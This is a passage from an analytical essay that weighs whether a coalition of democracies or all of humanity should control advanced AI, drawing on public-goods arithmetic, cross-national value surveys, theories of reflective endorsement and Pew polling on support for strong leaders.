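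If people value private goods k times as much as the shared good, a deal to fund the shared good is worthwhile only when more than k people take part. In the paper's main example, k is 5 billion, and ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't.

A coalition of 760 million people with these preferences would spend nothing on the shared good, whereas the whole world would fund it. If k were a million, both would fund it. Adding the rest of humanity changes whether the good is funded only when k is between 760 million and 8.2 billion. Forethought calls ratios in the thousands or millions quite plausible and ratios in the billions somewhat plausible. In its later piece, it is more sceptical of ratios well above a million, because people may barely be able to tell such a weak preference from none.

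The result also depends on everybody paying, but each person would prefer to make copies while everyone else pays for the shared good. Forethought models a voluntary contract among 100 million people that takes effect if 90% sign. Each signer would pay $1 and get the equivalent of $900, yet the contract would succeed only 0.001% of the time, because people would hope to benefit without signing. Taxation avoids this problem, so a coalition that can tax could fund more shared goods than a worldwide body that can't, despite having far fewer people.

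People may prefer smaller deals too. If a billion nationalists value their nation's good a hundred times as much as a good that all ten billion people share, they will do better by coordinating among themselves. With other kinds of preference, including more people doesn't increase what goes to shared goods. People who give a fixed fraction of their income to shared causes won't give more when more people join. And if private wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may leave more for shared goods than billions of people who each satisfy their own wants first.

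The table compares the options, assuming that everyone counted holds some power. The United States column covers about 347 million people and assumes that the country remains a democracy. In the third row, the view is a thousand times rarer among Americans and coalition members than worldwide.

| | One ruler | United States | Eight democracies | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude | 0 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
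| Chance of including a one-in-a-million view, if it is equally common everywhere | 0.0001% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| The same chance, if the view is much rarer inside | Close to 0 | 29% | 53% | Almost 100% |
| Share for a view that 20% of the world but 2% of members hold | All or nothing | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Largest k at which people would fund a shared good | 1 | 347 million | 760 million | 8.2 billion |

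The coalition is barely better than the United States alone on most of these measures. Forethought's difference of eight orders of magnitude is between a coalition and an autocrat, not between a coalition and a single large democracy. The main argument for a coalition over single-state control therefore has to be that its members can restrain each other.

### Whether outsiders have a claim to a say

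Even if excluding Kenya reduced the future's value by only a tenth, or not at all, a Kenyan could reasonably object to being excluded. People who must live under a set of rulers, perhaps permanently, seem to have a claim to some part in choosing them, whatever the effect on total value. Jordan Ryan's appeal to legitimacy rests partly on the same idea. Forethought accepts that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many ways of achieving it are illegitimate. MacAskill explicitly leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just process.

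Forethought replies that most beings who matter morally, including future people, animals and any digital minds with moral status, would have no representation under any of the options. This is a strong point about how little of the future's population a wider vote would cover. If only another 100 billion people ever live, the 8.2 billion alive now are less than 8% of all present and future people, and the coalition's members are 0.7%.

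This argument is much weaker as an answer to the Kenyan. Unlike people who don't exist yet, a Kenyan can say how they want to vote. A country's inability to give infants the vote doesn't excuse denying it to women. Future people and animals depend on living people to speak for them, so their lack of a vote is a reason to care who the voters are, but it doesn't show that the voters should come from eight countries.

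It is harder to say how much the claim should count against other considerations. If it is one value among several, a large enough gain in safety could outweigh it. But it may be a limit on what anyone may do, in which case no payment to outsiders would justify ruling them permanently without their consent, although a temporary coalition with a binding date for sharing power might be acceptable. Satisfying the claim in full would mean that the coalition's members lose most of their control, since outsiders would outnumber them almost ten to one under equal voting. They would lose far less if each country had a veto over what happens on its own territory, and this would meet the part of the claim that matters most to people's daily lives.

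## How far human values differ within and between countries

Surveys show that on most questions people differ far more from their compatriots than national averages differ from each other. A government that answers only to Americans would therefore probably still hear most of the moral views held by Kenyans and Indonesians. But even a fairly small gap between averages can make the majority view in one country a minority view in another, and on some subjects the gaps are large.

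### Splitting the variation

Suppose that two people in each of two countries rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is for children to obey. In the first country they answer 2 and 8, and in the second 4 and 10. The country averages are 5 and 7, and the average of all four answers is 6.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. For all four people it is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. Each country's average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 1. Each person is 3 points from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 9, and the two add up to the total. The between-country share, the fraction of total variance due to differences between country averages, is therefore 1/10, or 0.1. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation.

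When the difference between two countries accounts for a tenth of the variance in their people's answers, the answers still overlap a lot. If answers in each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the lower average will outscore a random person from the other about 32% of the time.

A share of 0.1 is also enough to change the result of a vote. On a yes/no question, two countries of equal population have that share if 34% of people say yes in one and 66% in the other. Each country has many people on both sides, but their referendums would have opposite results.

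### What the surveys find

The broadest test is *Whence differences in value priorities* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), which used three datasets that each measure values differently. One covers 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The others are representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and, from the World Values Survey, 84,887 people in 62 countries. Values varied more within countries than between them. In almost every country, people agreed that values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were highly important. Only conformity values seemed likely to be part of a shared national culture.

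Because these values are abstract, countries probably look more alike than they would on practical questions. Two people can both value security but disagree about whether divorce is ever justified. Whoever writes a constitution for a powerful AI system will have to settle many practical questions like that one.

*Differences in work values* (2014) gives a more precise figure for one domain. About 85% of the variation in individuals' answers was within countries, and about 15% was between them. The questions were based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist known for ranking countries on dimensions such as individualism.

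Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, sorted 61,299 people from 33 European countries into six groups by their answers to 21 questions about their values. All six groups appeared in every country, but in different proportions. Nordic and Western European countries had a fairly even mix, whereas people in post-communist and Mediterranean countries were more concentrated in a few groups. The largest group, with 38% of Europeans, had no strong preferences among the values.

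### The case for national cultures

Some researchers think this understates how much nations matter. Magun and colleagues describe a 2012 paper in which Michael Minkov and Hofstede compared the average values of regions and found that regions often cluster with others in the same country. Minkov and Hofstede concluded that the nation is still a defensible unit for studying culture.

Their finding is compatible with a low between-country share of variance, because averaging removes most individual differences. If the share is 0.1 and each region has a sample of 100 people, individual variation adds only 0.9/100 = 0.009 to the variance of a regional average, while differences between countries add 0.1. Regions would then cluster clearly by nation, even though nationality would be a poor predictor of a person's answer to any one question.

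Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel wrote in 2010 that differences between countries "dwarf" the differences within them, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Magun and colleagues report that, on the values they study in Europe, national averages differ much less than people within each country do. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Inglehart and Welzel's map of world cultures relies heavily on religion, sexual morality and deference to authority. Answers from about 147,000 people in 88 countries show that views on religion, sexuality, social trust and outsiders vary a lot by country, while economic values vary less. If 95% of people in one country and 40% in another consider God very important in their lives, the share of variance that lies between the two countries is about 0.34.

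Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured the distance between whole cultures. They borrowed a statistic from genetics and treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. For any question, the distance between two countries is

(H_T − H_g) / H_T,

where H_T is how often two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is how often two people from the same country do. The distance is 0 if both countries have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. They averaged this over many questions about values, beliefs and behaviour, using 170,247 people in 80 countries surveyed between 2005 and 2014.

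| | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| Russia | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Alliances follow these cultural distances only loosely. Brazil, a founding member of the Chinese-led WAICO, is culturally closer to the United States than Germany or Japan is. South Koreans are closer to the Chinese than to Americans. A coalition chosen for its chip factories and shared security interests would therefore include some cultural variety, but no culture similar to Egypt's.

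The distance between two countries is smaller than the corresponding between-country share for the whole world, because two countries show only part of the spread among many. If country averages vary independently, a typical distance of 0.1 between pairs implies a worldwide between-country share of about 0.18. Most countries in the data are at a distance of 0.07 to 0.18 from the United States.

### Small differences add up

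Another reason not to dismiss nationality is that it can usually be predicted from a person's answers to many questions taken together. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained models to predict which of two countries a person came from, using up to 189 questions from one wave of the World Values Survey. They tested each model on people whose answers were not used to train it. In comparisons of the United States with each of 59 other countries, the models were right 95.5% of the time on average, and at least 89.8% of the time for every country. In comparisons of China with other countries, the average was 97.8%.

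This too is possible when most variation is within countries. If 10% of the variation is between countries, one question allows a correct guess about 63% of the time. If the questions were independent, 25 would be enough to reach 95%.

The same calculation implies that only about one person in 2,300 in the first country would lean as far towards the second country's answers, across those 25 questions taken together, as the second country's median citizen does. If the first country were the United States, that would be about 150,000 people, so an outlook that is ordinary in the second country would exist in the first, but only among a tiny minority.

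Some of the models' accuracy may reflect how people answer surveys and how translators worded them, since a model can use any consistent difference. The rankings also depend on the method. Liew and colleagues' distances from the United States correlate at 0.76 with those of Muthukrishna and colleagues, but their distances from China correlate at only 0.63. India is moderately close to the United States in the table above but among the most distant countries in the newer analysis.

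### What distorts the figures

Survey errors can raise or lower the between-country share. Careless or random answers lower it, because they add variation among individuals without moving national averages. *Differences in work values* points this out about its own estimate that 85% of variation lies within countries. If, say, 40% of the total variation in its data were noise, the true between-country share would be 0.15/0.60, or 25%, rather than 15%.

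People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman in a very religious town might call herself "not especially religious" although she prays every day. This reference-group effect hides real differences between countries.

Response styles and translation can make survey answers differ between countries even where values don't. In some countries people tend to choose the ends of a scale, or to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. A translator may also pick a word for "obey" that sounds harsher than the original. If such a word lowered both answers in the first country of the four-person example by one point, to 1 and 7, the gap between the averages would grow from 2 points to 3. The between-country share would double from 10% to 20%, though nobody's values had changed.

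Researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and did the same at the other end of the scale, so that only opposite answers counted as different. This removes the effect of extreme answering, but also any real difference in how strongly people hold a view. Magun and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. The scores then show each person's priorities, and someone who rates everything highly no longer appears to value everything more. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether response styles or reference-group effects explained their results, and ruled both out.

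Translation seems less of a problem for broad values than one might fear. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, people gave examples of what particular values meant to them. Participants in another country could match most of these examples to the right value, and the examples mostly varied more within countries than between them. However, careless answering affects every survey and none of these remedies removes it, so the true shares of variation between countries are probably somewhat higher than the raw ones.

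### Whether countries are growing apart

Talhelm (2026) argues in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that trade, schooling and the internet sometimes make countries less alike. Between 1981 and 2022, the standard deviation between countries rose by 28% across 40 value questions in the World Values Survey, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The survey added countries over the period, but values also diverged among the countries that took part throughout.

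In the survey's early rounds, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest rounds, the figures were 18% and 49%. The share of the variation in answers that lies between the two countries therefore rose from 0.005 to 0.11.

A 28% rise in the standard deviation is a 64% rise in variance. If variation within countries had stayed the same, a between-country share of 0.10 would have risen to about 0.15. In the survey, variation within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend.

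Much of the widening is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it is greatest on questions such as homosexuality, euthanasia and divorce. This weakens the idea that a coalition of rich democracies can stand in for humanity, because its core members have moved away from the rest. But the divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values differed clearly more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not measurably increase after that. In *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026), the Policy Institute at King's College London announced that it would collect new data by running the British parts of both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

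Talhelm's explanation is that modernisation makes people wealthier and gives them more freedom to act on values they already had, so differences that poverty suppressed begin to show. One piece of evidence comes from China, where growing rice forced farmers to cooperate on irrigation and growing wheat did not. The correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism, measured by things like living in three-generation households, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although the economies of rice provinces grew slightly faster than those of wheat provinces. With only about 30 provinces, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

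Another of Talhelm's examples fits less well. As Hong Kong grew richer, the share of its people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while Canada's fell from 53% to 47%. Wealth affected the two places differently, but they ended up much closer together on this question.

Talhelm accepts that modernisation has reduced other differences. Languages are disappearing quickly, and birth rates fall almost everywhere as countries develop. The seed model also doesn't yet specify when differences should grow or shrink. If the model is right about values, a large increase in wealth from AI could make countries less alike than current surveys suggest. A coalition whose values roughly matched the world's at the start might then match them less well.

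### How many people a country counts as

One way to see what the between-country share means for the three options is to ask how well a few countries' average would match the world's. The following illustration assumes that countries are equally large and that someone picks K of them at random, with everyone in those countries counted. If the between-country share is ρ and the variance among all people is σ², the average of the K countries misses the world average with a variance of ρσ²/K. The average of n people picked at random from the whole world misses it with a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

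n = K/ρ.

With a share of 0.1, one country's average is about as close to the world average as the average of 10 people picked at random from around the world. A larger population doesn't bring it closer, because all the citizens share whatever makes their country unusual.

| Between-country share | One country | Nine countries | 195 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 people | 180 | 3,900 |
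| 0.10 | 10 | 90 | 1,950 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 60 | 1,300 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 30 | 650 |

The 195 countries in the last column are essentially the whole world, so their average matches today's world average exactly. The figure of 1,950 makes sense only if today's countries are themselves a sample, for instance of the cultures that history could have produced.

Ten people are a tolerable sample of humanity for estimating an average. If differences between countries make up a 0.1 share of the variance, one country's average will typically differ from the world average by about a third of the standard deviation among individuals, and the average of nine random countries by about a tenth. If 20% of the world's people hold some view, the proportion in one country will typically be within about 13 percentage points of that, and the proportion in nine random countries within about 4. A random group of nine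 would be very unlikely to have a proportion as low as the 2% in the earlier example.

A coalition's members aren't chosen at random, though. Suppose that half of the variation between countries is between cultural regions, and that all nine members come from the same region. The variance of their average is then 0.05σ² + 0.05σ²/9, and the nine count as only 18 people instead of 90. Adding more members from that region could not raise that number above 20. For the view that 20% of the world holds, the coalition's share would typically differ by 9 points, so 11% or 29% of its people might hold it.

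Which countries join therefore matters more than how many. Under these assumptions, two countries from different regions would count as 20 people, more than nine countries from the same region. India would be an especially useful member because its own regions differ so much. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance of 0.11 between Indian regions, compared with 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States.

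### From citizens to decisions

The variety of citizens' values affects the future only if institutions reflect it in their decisions, and many do this badly. If the two countries where 34% and 66% of people would answer yes each decide by simple majority, the first country's policy will be no and the second's will be yes. All of the variation in policy is then between the countries, although only a tenth of the variation among people was. A system that divided resources or seats in proportion to support would preserve both views in both countries.

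Political parties can represent differences in values in government, and American parties have come to do this better. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, looked for the division of a society into two groups that makes each group as uniform in its values as possible. Across 81 countries, this division accounted for 41.5% of the disagreement among citizens in the latest wave of data. Dividing people by ethnicity accounted for 3.4%, and by gender 1.3%, so a body with seats reserved for ethnic groups would not necessarily reflect how people disagree. In the United States, the two-group division has accounted for around 40% of disagreement for forty years. The division between Democratic and Republican voters accounted for less than 5% before 2000, but around 15% in the last decade. Both groups now have a party, but the one that loses an election may have little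 say over an AI project until the next election.

The people who sit in international bodies are not typical of their countries either. Delegates usually have university degrees, and White and Muthukrishna's *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) finds, from data on 268,992 people in 95 countries, that more educated people have values closer to those of Western societies. In 70% of the countries, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), more educated people were significantly closer to the United States. Russians with little schooling were very distant from Americans, but the distance was much smaller for Russian graduates. Income and social status had no such effect. The values of 195 delegates on a council would probably vary less than those of the populations they came from. The same is probably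 true of the students and teachers in Fischer and Schwartz's largest set of countries.

If a single leader decides for each country, most of the variety of values within it is lost. If leaders follow their personal values and are no more typical than randomly chosen citizens, then with a between-country share of 0.1, one country counts as 1 person instead of 10, nine countries as 9 instead of 90, and 195 countries as 195 instead of 1,950. A single country whose institutions reflected all its citizens would therefore track the world's average values slightly better than a council of nine such leaders.

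## Whether liberal democratic values are what people would endorse on reflection

If people everywhere would support free speech, equal rights and elected government once they knew more and had time to reflect, a coalition of democracies would already hold roughly the values that outsiders would come to hold. Excluding outsiders from control of advanced AI would then lose little. If they would settle on different values, the coalition could make permanent a set of values that much of humanity would reject.

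### What endorsement on reflection means

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of this kind of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with moral judgements they are confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for general principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems weaker, and continues until the principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

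Suppose someone believes that people should keep whatever they earn, and also that the state should pay for a sick child's treatment when the parents can't. These beliefs conflict because the state would need taxes to pay for the treatment. The person might decide that some taxation is fair, or that treatment should be left to charity. A thorough version of this process, known as wide reflective equilibrium, also requires them to consider rival theories and the arguments for them. Two careful people who start from different judgements may still reach different conclusions, and Rawls left open whether they would agree.

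In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to a superintelligence acting for all of humanity. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI would work out what each person would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

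The AI would then act where these improved wishes agree. A firm preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes diverge unpredictably, it would leave the options open. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky used Rawls's term when he wrote of the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species".

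Yudkowsky argues for counting everyone's wishes by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to count the whole world's wishes, since they would never agree to count only his side's. They would give him the same advice for the same reason, so he follows it. By this reasoning, an American who would want a Chinese project to count American wishes should want an American project to count Chinese ones.

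A coalition could follow this advice without giving outsiders a vote, by instructing its AI to work out what all 8.2 billion people would want. But the coalition would choose the method, check the results and decide whether to carry on, so outsiders would rely on its good faith.

Yudkowsky also warns people against extrapolating other people's wishes themselves. He thinks a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's deeper wishes while that person objects. A coalition that overruled Egyptians on the grounds that they would be liberals if they thought about it would be doing what he warns against.

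### Liberal values and liberal institutions

"Liberal democracy is what people would endorse" can mean that liberal values are correct, that nearly everyone would accept them after reflection, or that liberal institutions let people keep reflecting and change their minds. The claim about institutions needs much less evidence, because it requires only that people can hear opposing arguments, say unpopular things, organise, and replace rulers who turn out to be wrong. Someone could accept that claim and still think most liberals are mistaken about religion or the family.

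Forethought relies mainly on the claim about institutions. It thinks democratic countries are more likely than authoritarian ones to allow extensive moral reflection, compromise and trade. The change in American opinion on same-sex marriage is a good example of such reflection. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans supported it in 1996 and about 70% did by the early 2020s. American campaigners could keep arguing for it while they were a small minority, which campaigners in Iran cannot do.

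In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares decisions about AI to the United States Constitutional Convention, and favours locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments over locking in any particular outcome. The Convention also shows how such a process can fail. The delegates of 1787 included a procedure for amending the constitution, but they protected the slave trade until 1808. Enslaved people, who had the most reason to want an amendment, could not vote on one, and the country abolished slavery only after a civil war.

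Outsiders would be in a similar position under a coalition. Its institutions would let Japanese and Canadian voters change policy when they changed their minds. Kenyans who changed their minds could affect policy only by persuading people who had votes. The claim about institutions is therefore a strong reason to prefer democracies to autocracies as controllers of AI, but a much weaker reason to exclude Kenyans from control.

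Showing that excluding outsiders loses little expected value requires the stronger claim that people would converge. In the earlier example with a square-root scale, excluding outsiders cut expected value by about 16%. The expected loss falls to 8% if there is a 50% chance that insiders and outsiders would end up with the same view anyway, and to below 2% if that chance is 90%.

### Reasons to expect agreement

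Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart have the largest body of evidence that people value freedom more as their lives become safer and they get more education. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel measures how much people value freedom with twelve World Values Survey questions about independence in children, tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, equality for women, and people's say in government and at work. He argues that freedoms are of little use to people struggling to survive, but become more useful as income, schooling and contact with others grow, so people value them more and eventually demand them as rights.

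If Welzel is right, a world made rich by AI should become more liberal. But his theory describes how security changes people's values, and good reasoning might change them differently. A farmer's son who moves to the city may stop valuing obedience because he no longer depends on his relatives, without considering any argument about it. Whether this counts as reflection depends on whether he would approve of the change if he understood what caused it.

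In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that a value is universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, even if not everyone already agrees. This is close to asking what they would endorse on reflection. He gives three reasons to value democracy, none of which depends on people becoming rich. Taking part in politics is valuable in itself, elections and a free press force governments to respond to people's needs, and public discussion helps people work out what their needs are. His best-known evidence that democracy makes governments respond is that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press.

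Sen also points to India's 1977 election. Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties under a state of emergency, and one of the world's poorest electorates voted her out. This counts against the view that people care about freedom only once they are financially comfortable. But Sen's reasons support accountable government much more directly than they support liberal views on divorce or religion.

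Deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closest to an experiment on reflection. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire and read balanced briefing material. They then discuss the subject in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same questionnaire again.

| Poll | View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
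| Texas, 1996–98 | Willing to pay more for renewable energy | 52% | 84% |
| Bulgaria, 2007 | Close separate Roma schools and integrate the children | 42% | 66% |
| United States, 2019, Republicans only | Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country | 79% | 40% |
| United States, 2019 | American democracy is working well | 30% | 60% |

These are large changes for a few days of discussion, and in Bulgaria and among Republicans they favoured people the participants might have seen as outsiders. The method also works in countries without national democracy. In 2005 about 235 residents of Zeguo, a Chinese township, discussed which public works to build. Their support for sewage treatment rose, and the local government funded their top choices.

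But officials in Zeguo had drawn up the list of projects, and choosing a sewage plant doesn't require anyone to question one-party rule. None of the polls in the table included a choice between liberal democracy and a serious rival. They show that ordinary people change their minds when they get information and hear from others, but they are only weak evidence about what people from very different cultures would value after years of deliberation.

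### Reasons to expect disagreement to last

Talhelm found that values have moved apart in recent decades even as most countries grew richer, perhaps because wealth frees people to act on values they already had. If reflection works the same way, a devout person who thinks harder may become more thoughtfully devout, and the gap between that person and a secular liberal will remain.

Rawls didn't expect every reasonable society to be liberal. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It doesn't attack its neighbours, respects basic human rights, and lets people practise other religions, and its rulers consult every group before making decisions. Rawls calls such a people "decent" and argues that liberal peoples should treat it as an equal member of international society, without pressing it to become liberal.

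Kazanistan shows that a society can have a good claim to govern itself before anyone settles whether its citizens would endorse liberalism on reflection. It doesn't show that they would reject liberalism, because Rawls still thought a liberal society more just. Whether Kazanistan could join a coalition would depend on the coalition's standard. It might meet Amodei's 2026 standard, which rules out repression with AI, but it would fail any test that required equal political rights. Most real autocracies are very unlike Kazanistan. Belarus, for example, imprisons opposition politicians and would fail Rawls's test too.

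Daniel Bell, a political theorist who has spent much of his career in China, defends a rival system in *The China Model* (2015). He proposes local elections, experiments at the middle levels of government, and top leaders chosen by examination and by their record in lower posts. He argues that voters are often badly informed and neglect people who can't vote, including foreigners and future generations. His point about foreigners raises a problem for a coalition that would govern billions of them, because its leaders would answer only to voters at home.

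But Bell's own system gives foreigners no more protection, since its top officials answer to no voters. Bell acknowledges that such officials may become corrupt, that the system may grow rigid, and that its legitimacy is hard to secure. It also has a weakness as a setting for reflection, because people who conclude that their leaders have made a serious moral mistake have no regular way to remove them.

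A more basic objection is that the test itself is liberal. It assumes that people improve their values by gathering information, questioning what they were taught and arguing with others as equals. Someone who believes that God has revealed how to live may regard this as a way of losing the truth. Yudkowsky partly answers this objection by saying that each person's own standards should govern how the AI extrapolates that person's wishes. The AI would then respect someone's wish to become more faithful instead of more sceptical.

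The answer works less well when the AI combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from individuals and gives no special weight to scripture, ancestors or the authority of a community. A believer could reasonably call that a liberal starting point. A result in favour of liberalism is weaker evidence when liberals designed the procedure, but the test isn't useless, because any other rule for combining wishes would favour somebody too.

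Yudkowsky accepted that reflection might produce illiberal results, and called it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He nevertheless refused to write a bill of rights into the AI at the start, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would include a bill of rights anyway. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the system off but could not alter it. A coalition that insisted on liberal rights in advance would protect minorities better against such a vote, but would risk making its own mistakes permanent.

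### The strong-leader survey

Forethought's more direct reason for preferring a coalition is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the eight countries most likely to join a coalition.

Forethought doesn't name the survey, but the wording and the countries match one that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in spring 2023. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 30,861 people. A footnote in Forethought's note lists 22 of the countries, leaving out the United States and Australia.

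Pew's own headline figure is very different. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. A median treats Sweden and India as one country each. Forethought doesn't explain its averaging, but its 64% fits a calculation in which each country counts in proportion to its population:

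| Way of averaging the 24 countries | Support for a strong leader or military rule |
|---|---|
| Median country (Pew) | 31% |
| Each country counts equally | 35–44% |
| Each person counts equally | 61–66% |
| Each person counts equally, without India | 44–52% |

The results are ranges because, for some countries, the calculation uses separate answers on strong leaders and on the military, which give only a minimum and a maximum for the share of people who support at least one. For the other countries, it uses combined figures. These include 71% for Mexico and 67% for Kenya, from Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism*, and 37% for Britain and 32% for the United States, from The Independent. The same method gives 29–35% for the eight likely coalition members, so Forethought's 31% looks right. Pew's median is also 31%, but that is a coincidence.

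Counting people equally makes sense if the question is how a world electorate would vote. But India has about 42% of the people in these 24 countries and accounts for about 35 of the 64 percentage points. If India joined the eight coalition members, their figure would rise from 31% to about 66%, slightly above the 64% for all 24 countries. India has already signed the Pax Silica declaration, so a coalition's figure may not stay low as it grows. Pew didn't survey China, the largest population that a coalition would probably exclude.

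The Indian answers are also hard to interpret. Pew asked about five systems separately, and people could call all of them good:

| | Direct democracy | Elected representatives | Experts | Strong leader | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 79% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Mexico | 77% | 78% | 73% | 50% | 58% |
| South Korea | 78% | 76% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| United States | 66% | 75% | 48% | 26% | 15% |
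| Sweden | 49% | 87% | 55% | 5% | 5% |

More Indians than Americans approved of elected representatives. But at least two thirds of Indians approved of every system on the list, including military rule and representative government, which are incompatible. Some were probably just being agreeable. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, Americans online and Swedes by telephone. Others may understand democracy differently. Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel found in *Democracy Misunderstood* (2019) that where liberal values are weak, many people who say they support democracy have an authoritarian idea of it.

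The wording may also have raised support for a strong leader. The question described one who can decide "without interference from parliament or the courts", and "interference" makes courts sound like a nuisance. EconoTimes' *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (October 2026) described a poll in which people were first given a definition of authoritarian government that included leaders with little accountability and no set limit on their time in office. Only 18% of Americans favoured it, compared with 32% for Pew's combined measure. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

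The answers aren't just noise, though. In countries where fewer people think it important that opposition parties can operate freely, more people support rule by a strong leader or the military. Only 47% of Indonesians considered free opposition parties important, and 77% supported at least one of the authoritarian systems. In Sweden the figures were 93% and 8%.

### From current views to reflective ones

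Pew Research Center asked for people's immediate reactions and gave them no information or time to discuss the question. Many of those reactions are unsettled. Between 2017 and 2023, support for a strong leader rose from 27% to 50% in Mexico, from 39% to 52% in Kenya and from 6% to 16% in Germany. Satisfaction with democracy, a separate question, can change even faster. Pew found that it rose from 28% to 61% in South Korea between 2025 and 2026, after an early election brought the opposition leader to power.

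Differences by education are rough evidence of how more knowledge might change people's views. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports that people with less education were more likely to approve of a strong leader in 15 countries and more accepting of military rule in 16. *Supporting democracy while tolerating autocracy* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) finds that many Europeans support democracy but are also open to authoritarian alternatives, and that views differ most consistently by education.

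But educated people are also richer on average, and income matters too. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported a strong leader or military rule, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes. Some of what looks like the effect of reflection may therefore be the effect of security, as Welzel's theory would predict.

In the eight likely coalition members, between 45% of people (in the Netherlands) and 66% (in South Korea) thought it would be good for experts to make decisions in place of elected officials. If the Indian answers about strong leaders are taken as evidence of settled values, these answers should be too, which would mean that many people in the coalition are sympathetic to a good part of Bell's case.

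Forethought's own argument is about the risk that voters will hand power to an autocrat. Voters could do that before reflecting, so the argument doesn't depend on what they would endorse on reflection. The survey is therefore relevant, if crude, evidence against immediately holding a world election with one vote per person. It is much weaker evidence against giving every country a veto over what happens on its own territory, or against admitting more voters later.

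People's views on world government also depend heavily on what kind is proposed. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, by Ghassim and Pauli, reports a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have 54% of the world's population. International majorities rejected the idea only when the researchers left the type of government unspecified and gave each country equal weight. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports large majorities in countries across the global South, North, East and West for a democratic world government that would deal with global problems such as climate change. Many of the people a coalition would leave out may therefore like the idea of a strong leader at home but still want any government above their own to be elected.

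## Whether a republic stays democratic once it dominates its rivals

The case for giving democracies control of advanced AI assumes that they will still be democracies afterwards. Writers since ancient Rome have doubted this because they thought a republic behaves well mainly when it fears someone. History gives their argument only mixed support. It better fits the explanation that rulers accept limits while they depend on many people who could refuse to cooperate, a dependence that AI could end.

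### Fear of a rival

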